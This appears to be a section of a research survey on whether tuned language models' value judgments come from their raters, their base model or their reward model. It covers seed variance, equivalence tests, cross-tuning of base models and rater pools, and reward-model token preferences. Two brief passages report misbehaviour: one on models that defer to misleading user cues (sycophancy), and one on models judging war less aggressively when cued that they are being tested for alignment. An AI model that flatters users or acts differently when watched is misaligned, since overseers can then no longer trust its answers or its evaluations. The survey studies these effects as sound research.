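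In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) later asked whether a model fits the public constitution better if its raters resemble the American public. They used sortition, the lottery that organisers use to choose members of a citizens' assembly, to pick 145 of the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable ratings. Quotas made the panel match US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The quotas did not cover where people lived, and only 56 of the 145 took part from the United States.

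The researchers used DPO to tune four copies of a purely pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tuned the first on the panel's ratings and the second on everyone's. For the third, they used everyone's ratings but gave more weight to the people whom the lottery was more likely to choose. For the fourth, they used the ratings of a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's makers had marked as representative of the United States. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all, then ranked the answers of the four copies and the untuned model from best to worst, five times per question.

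The last column of the table gives the average number of rivals, out of four, that each model outranked.

| Model | Training pairs | Average uses of each pair | Rivals outranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | none | none | 1.49 |
| Everyone | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Everyone, weighted | 57,750 | about 2 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's US subset | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Lottery panel | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |

The panel copy came first under every scoring method for which the paper gives a ranking, and the ranking was the same for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In direct comparisons with the copy tuned on everyone, the weighted copy won 52.0% of the time and the panel copy won 61.8%, where 50% would mean no preference.

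The 52.0% result is the better guide to the effect of representativeness, because both copies learned from essentially the same pairs for the same number of steps. But the weighting both favoured scarce demographic groups and gave people who had rated many answers no more influence than people who had rated few. Either change could account for the two points.

The larger result may be due to repeated training data rather than to who the raters were. Sana and colleagues gave every copy the same number of training steps, so copies with less data went through it more often, about 20 times for the copy tuned on the panel and twice for the copy tuned on everyone. Among the tuned copies, those that had repeated their data more often also ranked higher. The researchers noticed that these copies' parameters had moved further, and retrained them for fewer steps so that the movement matched. The ranking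 stayed the same, but the panel copy still went through its pairs more than 12 times on average, and the US subset copy about 7 times. The comparison did not include a copy tuned on 145 people drawn purely at random with equally many repetitions, which would show whether the panel's make-up mattered.

That retraining also gave a measure of noise. The weighted copy and the copy tuned on everyone did not change, but the gap between the shares of rivals they outranked fell from 0.076 to 0.066 when GPT-5.2 ranked the new line-up. The gap between two unchanged models can therefore move by about an eighth just because their rivals are different and the judge ranks the answers again.

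The published interval for the 61.8% is narrow, from 60.2% to 63.4%. It accounts for variation in the questions and the judge's rankings, but not for how the result might change with another draw of the lottery or another training run. Repeating the experiment with smaller models doesn't resolve this, because a panel that happened to contain careful raters would help a model of any size.

GPT-5.2 also had to rank the five answers even when two of them hardly differed. A copy can win 52% of comparisons with answers almost identical to its rival's, and it could win nearly all of them by reaching the same conclusions in slightly better prose. The experiment measured which answer better fits a publicly chosen principle, so it doesn't show whether any copy judged an act differently.

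### Four countries and the same opinions

A student project at Stanford compared raters by country. The students posted write-ups on the forum LessWrong, including *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*. Nobody has peer-reviewed the study, and the forum's automatic filter rejected write-ups of it under a rule against work that relies heavily on language models. The rejection concerns how the posts were written, but it is still a reason to treat the numbers with care.

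The students tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, each on about 600 pairs rated by PRISM participants from one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. They used only neutral conversations, to test whether ratings of everyday answers would pass national opinions on to a model. They then gave each copy international survey questions and compared the probabilities it assigned to the options with the distribution of answers from people in each country. A similarity of 1 would mean the two distributions were identical.

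All four copies matched American and British opinion best, with similarities of about 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chilean and Mexican opinion. To look for an effect of the raters, the students took each copy's similarity to its own country and subtracted its average similarity to the other three. The differences were +0.022 for the American copy, +0.021 for the British, −0.033 for the Chilean and −0.016 for the Mexican, and every confidence interval included zero.

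Four identical copies would produce nearly the same pattern. If every copy had a similarity of 0.74 to the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.71 to Chile and Mexico, the "American" copy's advantage would be 0.74 minus the average of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.71, or +0.02. The "Chilean" copy's would be 0.71 minus the average of 0.74, 0.74 and 0.71, or −0.02. The measure mostly reflects which countries the model already resembled. A better test holds the country fixed and checks whether the Chilean copy fits Chilean opinion better than the British copy does. The students also ran this test, and the British copy fitted slightly better, by 0.0024.

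The four tuned copies seem to have inherited their shared opinions from the base model rather than learned them from their raters. But the published comparisons leave out the untuned model, so nobody can say whether it already leaned towards American and British opinion or whether all four sets of ratings pushed it there. The comparison between countries is also uneven, because the surveys covered about 1,000 questions for the United States and the United Kingdom and only 200 to 500 for Chile and Mexico. The base model is freely available, and the students say that their code and tuned copies are public too, so someone could add the missing comparison cheaply.

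There is also little sign that the tuning had an effect. The students trained a classifier to tell the American copy's writing from the British copy's, and it was right 52.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Its results varied by almost 10 points between rounds of testing. The experiment had no positive control, and *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback* acknowledges that Qwen's pretraining biases "could easily swamp any tiny signals our fine-tuning introduces". Another possible cause is the similarity among candidate answers that Zhang and colleagues describe. The project illustrates the confound well, but it cannot establish that shared pretraining caused the agreement.

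### Random seeds as a yardstick

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. During tuning, these choices include the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of some of the added parameters, so two copies of a model tuned on the same ratings with different seeds will not behave identically.

Suppose a researcher asks copies of a model about 60 acts on which liberals and conservatives disagree, and records the percentage of answers that condemn the act. Among copies tuned on the same pool with different seeds, this percentage has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The difference between two such copies then has a standard deviation of 2.3 × √2, or about 3.3 points, and about one pair in twenty will differ by more than 6.4 points. If the researcher tunes one copy on liberal raters and one on conservative raters and finds a difference of 5 points,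 seeds alone could easily have produced it, and one run per pool isn't enough to tell whether they did.

The remedy is to tune several copies on each pool and compare the averages. Asking one pair of copies thousands more questions measures the difference between those two copies more precisely, but it doesn't show what another run would have produced. For example, the difference of 0.0024 between the British and Chilean copies has a p-value below 0.001 because the students tested it across many questions, but a second pair of copies might have reversed it.

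Changing the seed also leaves the raters the same. Ten runs on ratings from the same 200 conservatives show only how those 200 people's ratings affect a model. A claim about conservatives in general would need separate runs on ratings from new groups of conservatives, or at least from random subsets of the 200. Sana and colleagues could similarly have drawn a second panel from their lottery. If copies tuned on the two panels differed as much as the original panel copy and the copy tuned on everyone, the panel's advantage would have been due to chance in who was drawn.

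### Choosing the smallest difference that matters

Seed variation shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, but not whether it is large enough to matter. With enough runs, a researcher could detect a shift of a tenth of a point, and with too few, could miss a shift of 10 points. To call a shift small, the researcher has to state in advance how large a shift would matter.

The raters' own disagreement gives one reference point. Suppose 70% of the conservative ratings favour condemning the acts and 30% of the liberal ones do. Copies that mirrored their pools perfectly would differ by 40 points. The researcher might decide that a difference below 5 points, an eighth of that gap, is too little mirroring to affect the argument. A positive control gives a second reference point. If unanimous feedback moves the copies 60 points apart, 5 points is a twelfth of what the method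 can produce. Someone else might reasonably choose 3 points or 8. The exact threshold matters less than choosing it before seeing the results, because almost any difference can be made to look small afterwards.

Ali and colleagues estimate a difference of 4.9 points between the copies tuned on liberal and conservative raters, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 8.6. Whether that effect can be called small depends on the smallest difference a reader cares about. A reader who cares only about differences of 10 points or more can call it small, because the whole interval is below 10, but a reader who cares about 5 points can't, because the data are compatible with a difference well above 5.

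### Testing for sameness

A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two pools had the same effect. When the data are not surprising, researchers often write that there was no difference. But a small or noisy study will usually fail to find a difference whether or not one exists, because imprecise data are rarely surprising.

Ali and colleagues found that tuning on liberal and conservative ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity (p = 0.50), and concluded from this that subgroup tuning doesn't introduce unintended shifts in unrelated behaviour. They give no interval for this result in the text. If the estimate was about as precise as the one for female and male raters, the interval would extend to about 3 points on one side, nearly the size of the 3.5-point gender effect they count as real.

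An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as the smallest one of interest. The pools count as equivalent only if the data make that assumption implausible. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +5 points or more and one against −5 or less. If each uses the 5% level, this is the same as calculating the 90% confidence interval for the difference and calling the pools equivalent if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

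Say the researcher tunes five copies on each pool, with a different seed each time, and gets these percentages of condemning answers:

| Pool | Five copies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 64, 61, 66, 62, 67 | 64 |
| Liberal | 60, 63, 58, 62, 62 | 61 |

The difference is 3 points. The variance between seeds is 6.5 for the conservative copies and 4.0 for the liberal ones. The average is 5.25, which gives the standard deviation of 2.3. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 5.25 × (1/5 + 1/5), or 1.45 points.

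For the ordinary test, the 95% interval is 3 ± 2.31 × 1.45, or −0.3 to 6.3. (The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because there are only ten copies.) The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. For the equivalence test, the 90% interval is 3 ± 1.86 × 1.45, or 0.3 to 5.7. It extends beyond 5, so the test doesn't show that the pools are equivalent either. A paper that reported only "no significant effect of the rater pool" would lead many readers to think, wrongly, that the experiment had shown equivalence.

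Suppose the researcher tunes 15 copies on each pool, and the averages and the variation between seeds stay the same. The standard error falls to 0.84, the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7, and the 90% interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4. The difference is now significant, and the pools are also equivalent by the researcher's standard. Both can be true because the raters do affect the copies, but by less than the amount the researcher had decided would matter, which is what it should mean to claim that rater pools shift outputs only slightly.

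The number of copies needed depends mostly on how close the true difference is to the limit. With this much variation between seeds, five copies per pool would pass the test nearly nine times in ten if there were no true difference. If the true difference were 3 points, about 17 copies per pool would be needed to pass four times in five. Training that many is practical with LoRA and a small model, but much less so with a large one.

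### Averages can hide reversed verdicts

Equivalent averages still don't show that the models give the same verdicts. The liberal copies might condemn 30 of the 60 acts and the conservative copies the other 30, and the averages would be equal. A difference of 3 points could come from a slight shift on every act or from a complete reversal on about two of them. The distinction matters for an argument that rests on one verdict, such as the one on the doctor who helps a patient die.

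The researcher should also count the acts on which two copies usually give opposite verdicts, and compare pairs from different pools with pairs from the same pool. Suppose two liberal copies with different seeds disagree on 4 of the 60 acts on average, as do two conservative copies, while a liberal and a conservative copy disagree on 9. Seeds alone would then account for about 4 of those 9 disagreements, leaving an excess of about 5. Törnberg and colleagues' Mistral copies gave different answers to 12% of survey questions, a figure that would be easier to interpret alongside one for same-pool pairs. The researcher can also set a limit for the excess, say 3 acts, and test it in the same way, but the intervals must allow for each copy appearing in many pairs.

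## Crossing several base models with several rater pools

When two copies of one base model are tuned on different ratings, any difference in their verdicts comes from the ratings or chance, so comparing them can't show how much the base contributes. To measure that, a researcher can use cross-tuning, which varies the base as well. The researcher tunes each of several base models on each of several datasets, here the ratings from each pool, and repeats every combination with several random seeds.

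Suppose a researcher tunes each of two base models on each of two rater pools, and records how often each copy answers "permissible" to a question about the doctor who helps a terminally ill patient die. Each rate below is an average over seeds.

| | Pool A | Pool B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Base 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

The base effect is the difference between the row averages, 0.31. The pool effect is the difference between the column averages, 0.05. Squaring each rate's distance from the overall average and adding the four squares gives a total variation of 0.0987. In a two-by-two table, the base's part of that total is the base effect squared, 0.0961, and the pools' part is the pool effect squared, 0.0025. The remaining 0.0001 arises because pool B raised the rate by 0.04 on base 1 and by 0.06 on base 2. The base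 accounts for 97% of the variation.

A study that used only base 1 would have found that both copies usually call the act wrong, while one that used only base 2 would have found that both usually call it permissible. Both studies would have described their own copies correctly and reported equally stable verdicts across raters.

The 97% figure depends on which bases the researcher picked. If base 2 had given 0.36 and 0.42, the pool effect would still be 0.05, but the base's share would drop to 65%. Reporting the effects themselves is safer, and a reader can compare them with a threshold chosen in advance.

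With five seeds per combination and the variation between seeds used earlier, 2.3 points, the pool effect of 5 points has a standard error of about 1 point. The pool effects on the two bases differ by 2 points, but that difference has a standard error of about 2, so it could easily be chance. Estimating such a difference, called an interaction, as precisely as a pool effect takes four times as many runs.

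Some interactions between base model and rater pool also come from measuring change in probabilities, because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when that probability starts near one half. A researcher who finds that tuning on a rater pool moved one base model further than another should repeat the comparison in log-odds before looking for a cause.

### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

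*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) introduced cross-tuning to find out where language models get cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on two instruction datasets, without rater pools or preference tuning.

The bases were OLMo-7B and T5-11B, both purely pretrained. The researchers chose them because their training data and recipes are public, and because the developers' tuned versions had opposite biases. On a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is, tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and tuned T5 scored +0.50. The tuned versions differed in both base and tuning data, so either could have caused the difference in bias.

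To separate the two, the researchers used LoRA to tune each base on both datasets with three seeds, which made 12 copies. One dataset, Tulu-2, contains conversations between users and assistants. The other, Flan, contains more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format, and the researchers cut it from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2.

They then measured 32 biases. For most of them, the copy answered two versions of a question, one neutral and one with a feature that misleads people. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of some equipment to set aside for a purpose, and in the second version they first asked whether the share should exceed 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the copy's answer shifted in the direction people's answers usually do.

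Each copy's 32 scores place it at a point in a 32-dimensional space. The researchers used the silhouette score to test whether copies lie closer to others with the same base or to others with the same tuning data. For each copy, let a be its average distance to the other copies in its group and b its average distance to the copies in the other group. The copy's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the overall score is the average over all copies. It is close to 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and about 0 for groups that overlap completely.

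Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by tuning data and an average of 0.014 for random groups. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times, the grouping by base model scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffles, but the grouping by tuning data did not. A finer analysis of the scores on separate scenarios gave 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for tuning data, both significant.

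Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their results fairly clearly show that the copies group better by base model than by tuning data, but even the grouping by base model is weak. Copies with the same base were on average 1.18 apart and copies with different bases 1.33, so sharing a base brought them only 11% closer. Sharing tuning data brought them 4% closer.

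The published scores for individual biases also show how much an overall comparison can hide. The table gives averages over three seeds for four of the 32 biases, with effects calculated from the published scores. Loss aversion is weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, and the endowment effect is overvaluing what one owns.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Base effect | Data effect |
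|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Belief bias and the framing effect, a change of choice when only the wording changes, both followed the base model. Loss aversion followed the tuning data. Every copy tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than every copy tuned on Flan, though the closest two were only 0.01 apart. For the endowment effect, the tuning data made a large difference on OLMo and a small difference in the opposite direction on T5. Of all 32 biases, the base model had the larger effect on 18 and the tuning data on 13, with one tie. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. On in-group bias, for example, the three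 T5 copies tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

So even when the base model matters more overall, a researcher can't assume that it explains any particular verdict. The verdict on the doctor might behave like the framing effect or like loss aversion, and the researcher would need a two-by-two table for that verdict to find out which.

### How far the result carries

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that outside teams had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using full tuning instead of LoRA, on either Tulu-2 or the ShareGPT chat logs. Grouping by base model again scored higher than grouping by tuning data, 0.096 against 0.014. The paper marks neither score as significant, and neither could have been, because there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best split can't beat 95% of random ones. One team had also tuned all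 three Mistral models, while other teams had tuned the Llama models, so the apparent influence of the base could partly be a difference between the teams' training recipes.

In the main experiment, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, tokenizer and size as well as pretraining text, so comparing these base models can't show that the text caused the biases. To isolate the text, researchers would have to pretrain one architecture on several bodies of text, as *Alignment Pretraining* did with accounts of AI. Itzhak and colleagues considered that too expensive. Even their own runs took about 5 days for OLMo and 10 for T5 on four GPUs.

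Nobody wrote Tulu-2 to encourage loss aversion or Flan to reduce it, whereas a study of rater pools would also pick pools that disagree about the act being judged. Opposed feedback from pools with very different values might well have produced larger data effects. Cognitive biases also differ from moral verdicts because logic and arithmetic settle whether a model has committed a fallacy, and people who write instruction data seldom take sides on framing effects as they do on assisted dying.

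Other studies disagree about which influence is stronger, partly because they measured different things. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) supports the view that the base model's influence is stronger. It measured gender bias in how models interpret pronouns, and found a correlation above 0.98 between purely pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. But instruction tuning also reduced the bias somewhat, which the correlation doesn't measure, since it would be perfect even if tuning halved every model's bias.

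*Value Drifts* suggests the opposite for stances. Its SFT stage also crossed base models with datasets, and on immigration both the Qwen and Llama models took on the leaning of whichever dataset they were trained on, WildChat or Alpaca. Each dataset's leaning was consistent across the test topics, which probably explains why these datasets influenced stances more than Tulu-2 and Flan influenced most biases.

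Some traits hardly appear before post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models change their answers in response to seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's suggested answer. Purely pretrained models almost never did. Their internal activity showed a trace of the tendency, but it was three to five times stronger in the tuned models. So if two tuned copies of a base model both defer to users, the base model's behaviour would not have predicted it.

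Rewording the question is one way to tell inherited answers from learned ones. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) looked at prompts on which Olmo-3-7B strongly favours one answer after SFT. Favourites that survived rewording were more often the answers that the purely pretrained model had already favoured, while those that changed were more likely to have come from SFT. If moral verdicts work the same way, which nobody has shown, a verdict on the doctor that holds up in ten wordings is more likely to come from the base model. Robustness to wording, which people often take as a sign of careful reasoning, would then be a sign of inheritance.

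### Reading the results

The next table shows four patterns a crossed study might find, given as rates of answering "permissible". It assumes that pool A mostly condemns the doctor, pool B mostly defends him, and a positive control changed the verdict on both base models.

| Pattern | Base 1, pools A and B | Base 2, pools A and B | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool effect, large base effect | 0.30, 0.34 | 0.60, 0.66 | Inheritance |
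| Both effects small | 0.12, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.16 | Tracking, or the same inheritance in both bases |
| Large pool effect | 0.20, 0.75 | 0.26, 0.80 | Mirroring |
| Pool effect differs by base | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.35, 0.80 | Inheritance on base 1, mirroring on base 2 |

If verdicts vary little between rater pools but a lot between base models, tracking the correct verdict can't explain the stability on both bases. If there is one correct verdict, at least one base usually gives a wrong one, and the models tuned from it kept giving it regardless of which pool rated them. The other base may be right, but the experiment doesn't show which base that is.

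When both effects are small, the case for tracking is stronger than a single base can provide. With one base, agreement was equally probable under tracking and inheritance, so it favored neither. Suppose two bases would inherit the same verdict 70% of the time, and copies that track the truth would agree across bases 90% of the time. Agreement then multiplies the odds of tracking over inheritance by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. This modest gain shrinks further if the bases learned from much the same text.

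Tuning can also make different base models more alike. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied models that combine images with text, and found that every pair of image models became more similar after further training to work with a frozen language model. The spread in similarity between pairs fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value. The researchers suggest that the frozen model pulled all the image models towards itself. Rater pools that reward the same style of answer could also make different bases converge, so the table should include the untuned bases.

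Agreement between tuned copies can be much better evidence when the untuned rates are also known. Suppose base 2 called the act permissible 60% of the time before tuning, and both of its copies did so about 15% of the time afterward. The base doesn't explain the change, and neither do the opinions of pool B, which defends the doctor. Tracking becomes a serious candidate explanation, but it's also possible that both pools rewarded the condemnations because they were better written.

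A large pool effect shows that raters can change this verdict on these base models. It suggests that the tuned models mirror their raters. One of the pools may be right, but the model tuned on that pool gives the right answer only as long as the right people rate it. The effect also provides a benchmark for judging the stability of other verdicts that have similar margins in the base models.

Pool effects that differ by base are easy to misreport. The average pool effect in the last row is 0.24, which describes neither base. The likely cause is the base margin, since base 1 was presumably far from even before tuning and base 2 was close to it. Comparing acts with similar margins on the two bases would test this. If the difference remains, one base may respond more to the same learning rate, in which case the positive controls should show the same imbalance.

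### Related models as data points

A researcher who tunes four bases on two pools with five seeds each has 40 copies. Treating them as 40 independent observations would be a mistake, because tests that assume independence would overstate the significance of the results. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) recounts that Francis Galton noticed this problem in 1889 in comparisons between societies, which share customs because they have a common history or have borrowed from one another. Joseph Felsenstein made the same point about biological species in 1985.

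Linguists have worked out the remedies in detail. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, tests the claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct speech sounds. When 1,182 languages are treated as independent, the correlation is 0.39 (interval 0.34 to 0.44). Jäger then splits each language's values into a part shared by its family and a part specific to the language. The correlation is 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them. If population growth caused languages to gain sounds, the correlation should also appear within families. Jäger instead attributes the pattern to a common cause connected with geography and historical accident.

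Some correlations remain after the correction. For example, languages that put grammatical markers at the front of words also tend to put words like "in" and "on" before the noun. Jäger finds a correlation of 0.73 between language families and 0.35 within them.

Grouping by family is still crude, because it treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Jäger therefore adds a family tree with branch lengths and assumes more similarity between languages that separated recently. The 0.35 comes from this version; without the tree, the within-family figure was too uncertain to interpret. Language models have a similar structure. Two copies with different seeds are the closest relatives, then copies of one base tuned on different pools, then copies of two bases from one developer. When developers don't document the ancestry, the method in *PhyloLM* (2024) can estimate it by comparing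 the tokens that models produce in the same contexts, much as geneticists compare variants of the same genes. The method correctly recovered known families of models.

The simplest remedy is to keep one member of each family, but this can greatly shrink the sample. The 1,626 languages in *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) belonged to only 175 independent lineages, 81 of them represented by a single language.

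Samples of language models can likewise contain fewer independent units than they appear to. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) collected 12,800 judgments of how willing a model would be to start a war, with and without a cue that the test was about alignment. The cue lowered willingness by 13.4 points on a 100-point scale. The analysis rightly groups the errors by model, which treats the 20 models, rather than the 12,800 judgments, as the independent units. But at least two of the models were versions of Google's Gemini, so there may be fewer than 20 independent units.

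In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) grouped 75 mostly instruction-tuned model configurations by family and compared their choices about whom a self-driving car should spare with people's choices. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, and this relationship held after allowing each family its own intercept and slope. But five groups give at best a rough estimate of how much families differ, and one of the five, "Other", combined models from unrelated developers.

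For a crossed study of rater pools, the usual statistical model is

rate = overall average + base + pool + base-by-pool interaction + seed noise.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses a model of this form to check whether its scores depend on the base model or the dataset. It removes one term at a time and tests whether the fit gets significantly worse. Estimating the interaction requires more than one run per combination. *DEPART* (2026), which compares language models across many languages, leaves out its three-way interaction because one observation per cell isn't enough to separate that interaction from noise.

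A researcher who wants to make a claim about these four bases can use all 40 copies to estimate the pool effect. To make a claim about language models in general, the researcher has to treat the bases as a sample of four and allow the pool effect to vary between them.

Suppose pool B raises the rate of "permissible" by 0.04, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.09 on the four bases, an average of 0.05. If the only uncertainty came from seeds, the 95% interval would run from about 0.035 to 0.065. Treating the four bases as the data points gives a standard deviation of 0.034 and a standard error of 0.017. The multiplier for four observations is 3.18, so the 95% interval runs from −0.004 to 0.104. The researcher can conclude that pool B shifted these four bases by about 5 percentage points on average, but not that it would shift a fifth base in the same direction.

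With only the two bases in the opening example, the same calculation gives an interval from −0.08 to 0.18, which rules out very little. The shuffling test in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment likewise shows that OLMo copies differ from T5 copies by more than chance, but two bases are too few to show that base models in general matter more than tuning data.

For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to add bases than seeds. Suppose the true pool effect varies between bases with a standard deviation of 3 points, and seeds vary by 2.3 points as before. Forty runs on two bases, with ten seeds per pool on each base, estimate the general pool effect with a standard error of 2.2 points. Forty runs on ten bases, with two seeds per pool on each, reduce the standard error to 1.2 points. This calculation assumes that the ten bases are unrelated. If they include the 3-billion and 8-billion versions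 of Llama-3 and several sizes of Qwen, the effective number of independent bases lies between the number of developers and the number of models, probably closer to the number of developers.

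## Whether the reward model already carries the base model's values

Changing the language model's base doesn't remove shared pretraining if all the copies learn from reward models with a common base. A pool of raters judges perhaps a few thousand answers. The reward model trained on those ratings scores far more answers that the language model writes during tuning, most of which no person reads. If the reward model's pretraining biases its scores towards one verdict, it pushes every copy tuned with it towards that verdict.

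Suppose a language model is equally likely to answer "wrong" or "permissible" when asked about a doctor who helps a patient die. Pool A's ratings train a reward model to score "wrong" 1 point above "permissible", and pool B's train one to score it 1 point below. With a penalty of β = 1, the tuning formula gives a pool A copy that answers "wrong" with probability 0.73 and a pool B copy that does so with probability 0.27. If both reward models instead come from a base that adds 1.5 points to "wrong", its net advantage becomes 2.5 points for pool A and 0.5 for pool B, and the probabilities rise to 0.92 and 0.62. If the same two reward models are used to tune a second language model that initially answers "wrong" 40% of the time, the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.52.

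All four copies usually condemn the doctor. In a crossed study that varied only the language model, the verdict would seem to hold across changes in raters and base model, and the researcher might attribute it to tracking.

DPO avoids this problem unless researchers let a reward model or another language model pick the preferred answers in place of people.

### "Freedom" and "love"

Developers usually turn a language model into a reward model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to inspect reward models by having them score every token in their vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those based on Google's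 Gemma 2. One developer had trained reward models on both bases with the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

The paper examined ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. Models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly. But in a regression that also included developer, size and benchmark position, position explained most of the similarity, and the base's contribution fell short of conventional statistical significance. Position and base were hard to separate because the top three models all had a Gemma base and the next six all had a Llama base.

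In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues measured the difference more systematically on the same ten models. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and scored words from two psychological dictionaries instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary lists 263 words about either agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "capability"), or communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "love").

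Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the "best" questions than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the "worst" questions. The averages for the two bases differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, so their ranks overlapped a good deal. For Gemma-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens in the full vocabulary included an average of five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

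The reversal matters because a word can score well simply by being common. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that most of the reward models gave higher scores to more frequent words, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. A bias toward frequent words would therefore not produce the reversal.

By this standard, the results from the second dictionary are less convincing. It sorts 2,040 words under five moral headings: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Gemma-based models ranked care words, like communion words, higher as the best thing and lower as the worst. But they ranked words for authority, loyalty and sanctity higher on both kinds of question. Those differences may reflect how the models handle the words more than what they value.

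### Following the difference back to pretraining

Christian and colleagues then asked the same questions of two language models of the kind that the reward models came from, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They compared the probabilities each model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. The instruction-tuned versions differed in the same way as the reward models, and so did the purely pretrained versions, on both the "best" and the "worst" questions.

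A second method needed no dictionary. According to the tuning formula, any two language models imply a reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. Apart from a constant, an answer's implied reward is proportional to ln(q / p), where p is its probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. The raw ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever say. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other gets 6.9, while an answer that rises from 10% to 50% gets only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied by the average of the two probabilities:

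score = ½(p + q) × ln(q / p).

The second answer now scores 0.48 and the first scores close to zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to reply with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure ranked those ten words highest.

Among the 85,517 shared tokens scored for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

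Inheritance predicts this resemblance between pretrained models, instruction-tuned models and reward models, but the resemblance doesn't show how much of a particular reward model's leaning comes from each stage. *RewardBench 2* (2025) suggests that later stages matter too. Its researchers trained reward models on the same preference data from different stages of one Llama model's development. The best reward model built on the pretrained version scored 64.9, compared with 72.8 for the best one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version. The benchmark mostly tests accuracy on matters such as mathematics and factual errors. If values carry over in the same way, reward models trained on different rater pools could share what Meta taught the base model in post-training as well as what it learned from its pretraining text.

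### Identical preference data on two bases

Ready-made reward models differ in their training data and settings, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings, going through the data twice. One run on each base used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection. The other runs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a larger collection. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored every token in its vocabulary with each saved version.

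In the Skywork runs, the gap between the bases was widest at the first saved version, narrowed over the next few, then stopped narrowing. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model moved towards "families" and away from "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, after roughly 50,000 pairs at 16 pairs per step. The models had not yet been through the collection once, so the remaining pairs were new to them, but training on them still didn't close the gap.

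Larger datasets left smaller gaps. Christian and colleagues estimate that it took about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. Even that wasn't enough for a third base, Qwen2.5-3B, whose reward model favoured communion words more strongly than Gemma's. On the Skywork data, its gap from the others did not narrow, and it still differed from Llama at 106,000 pairs.

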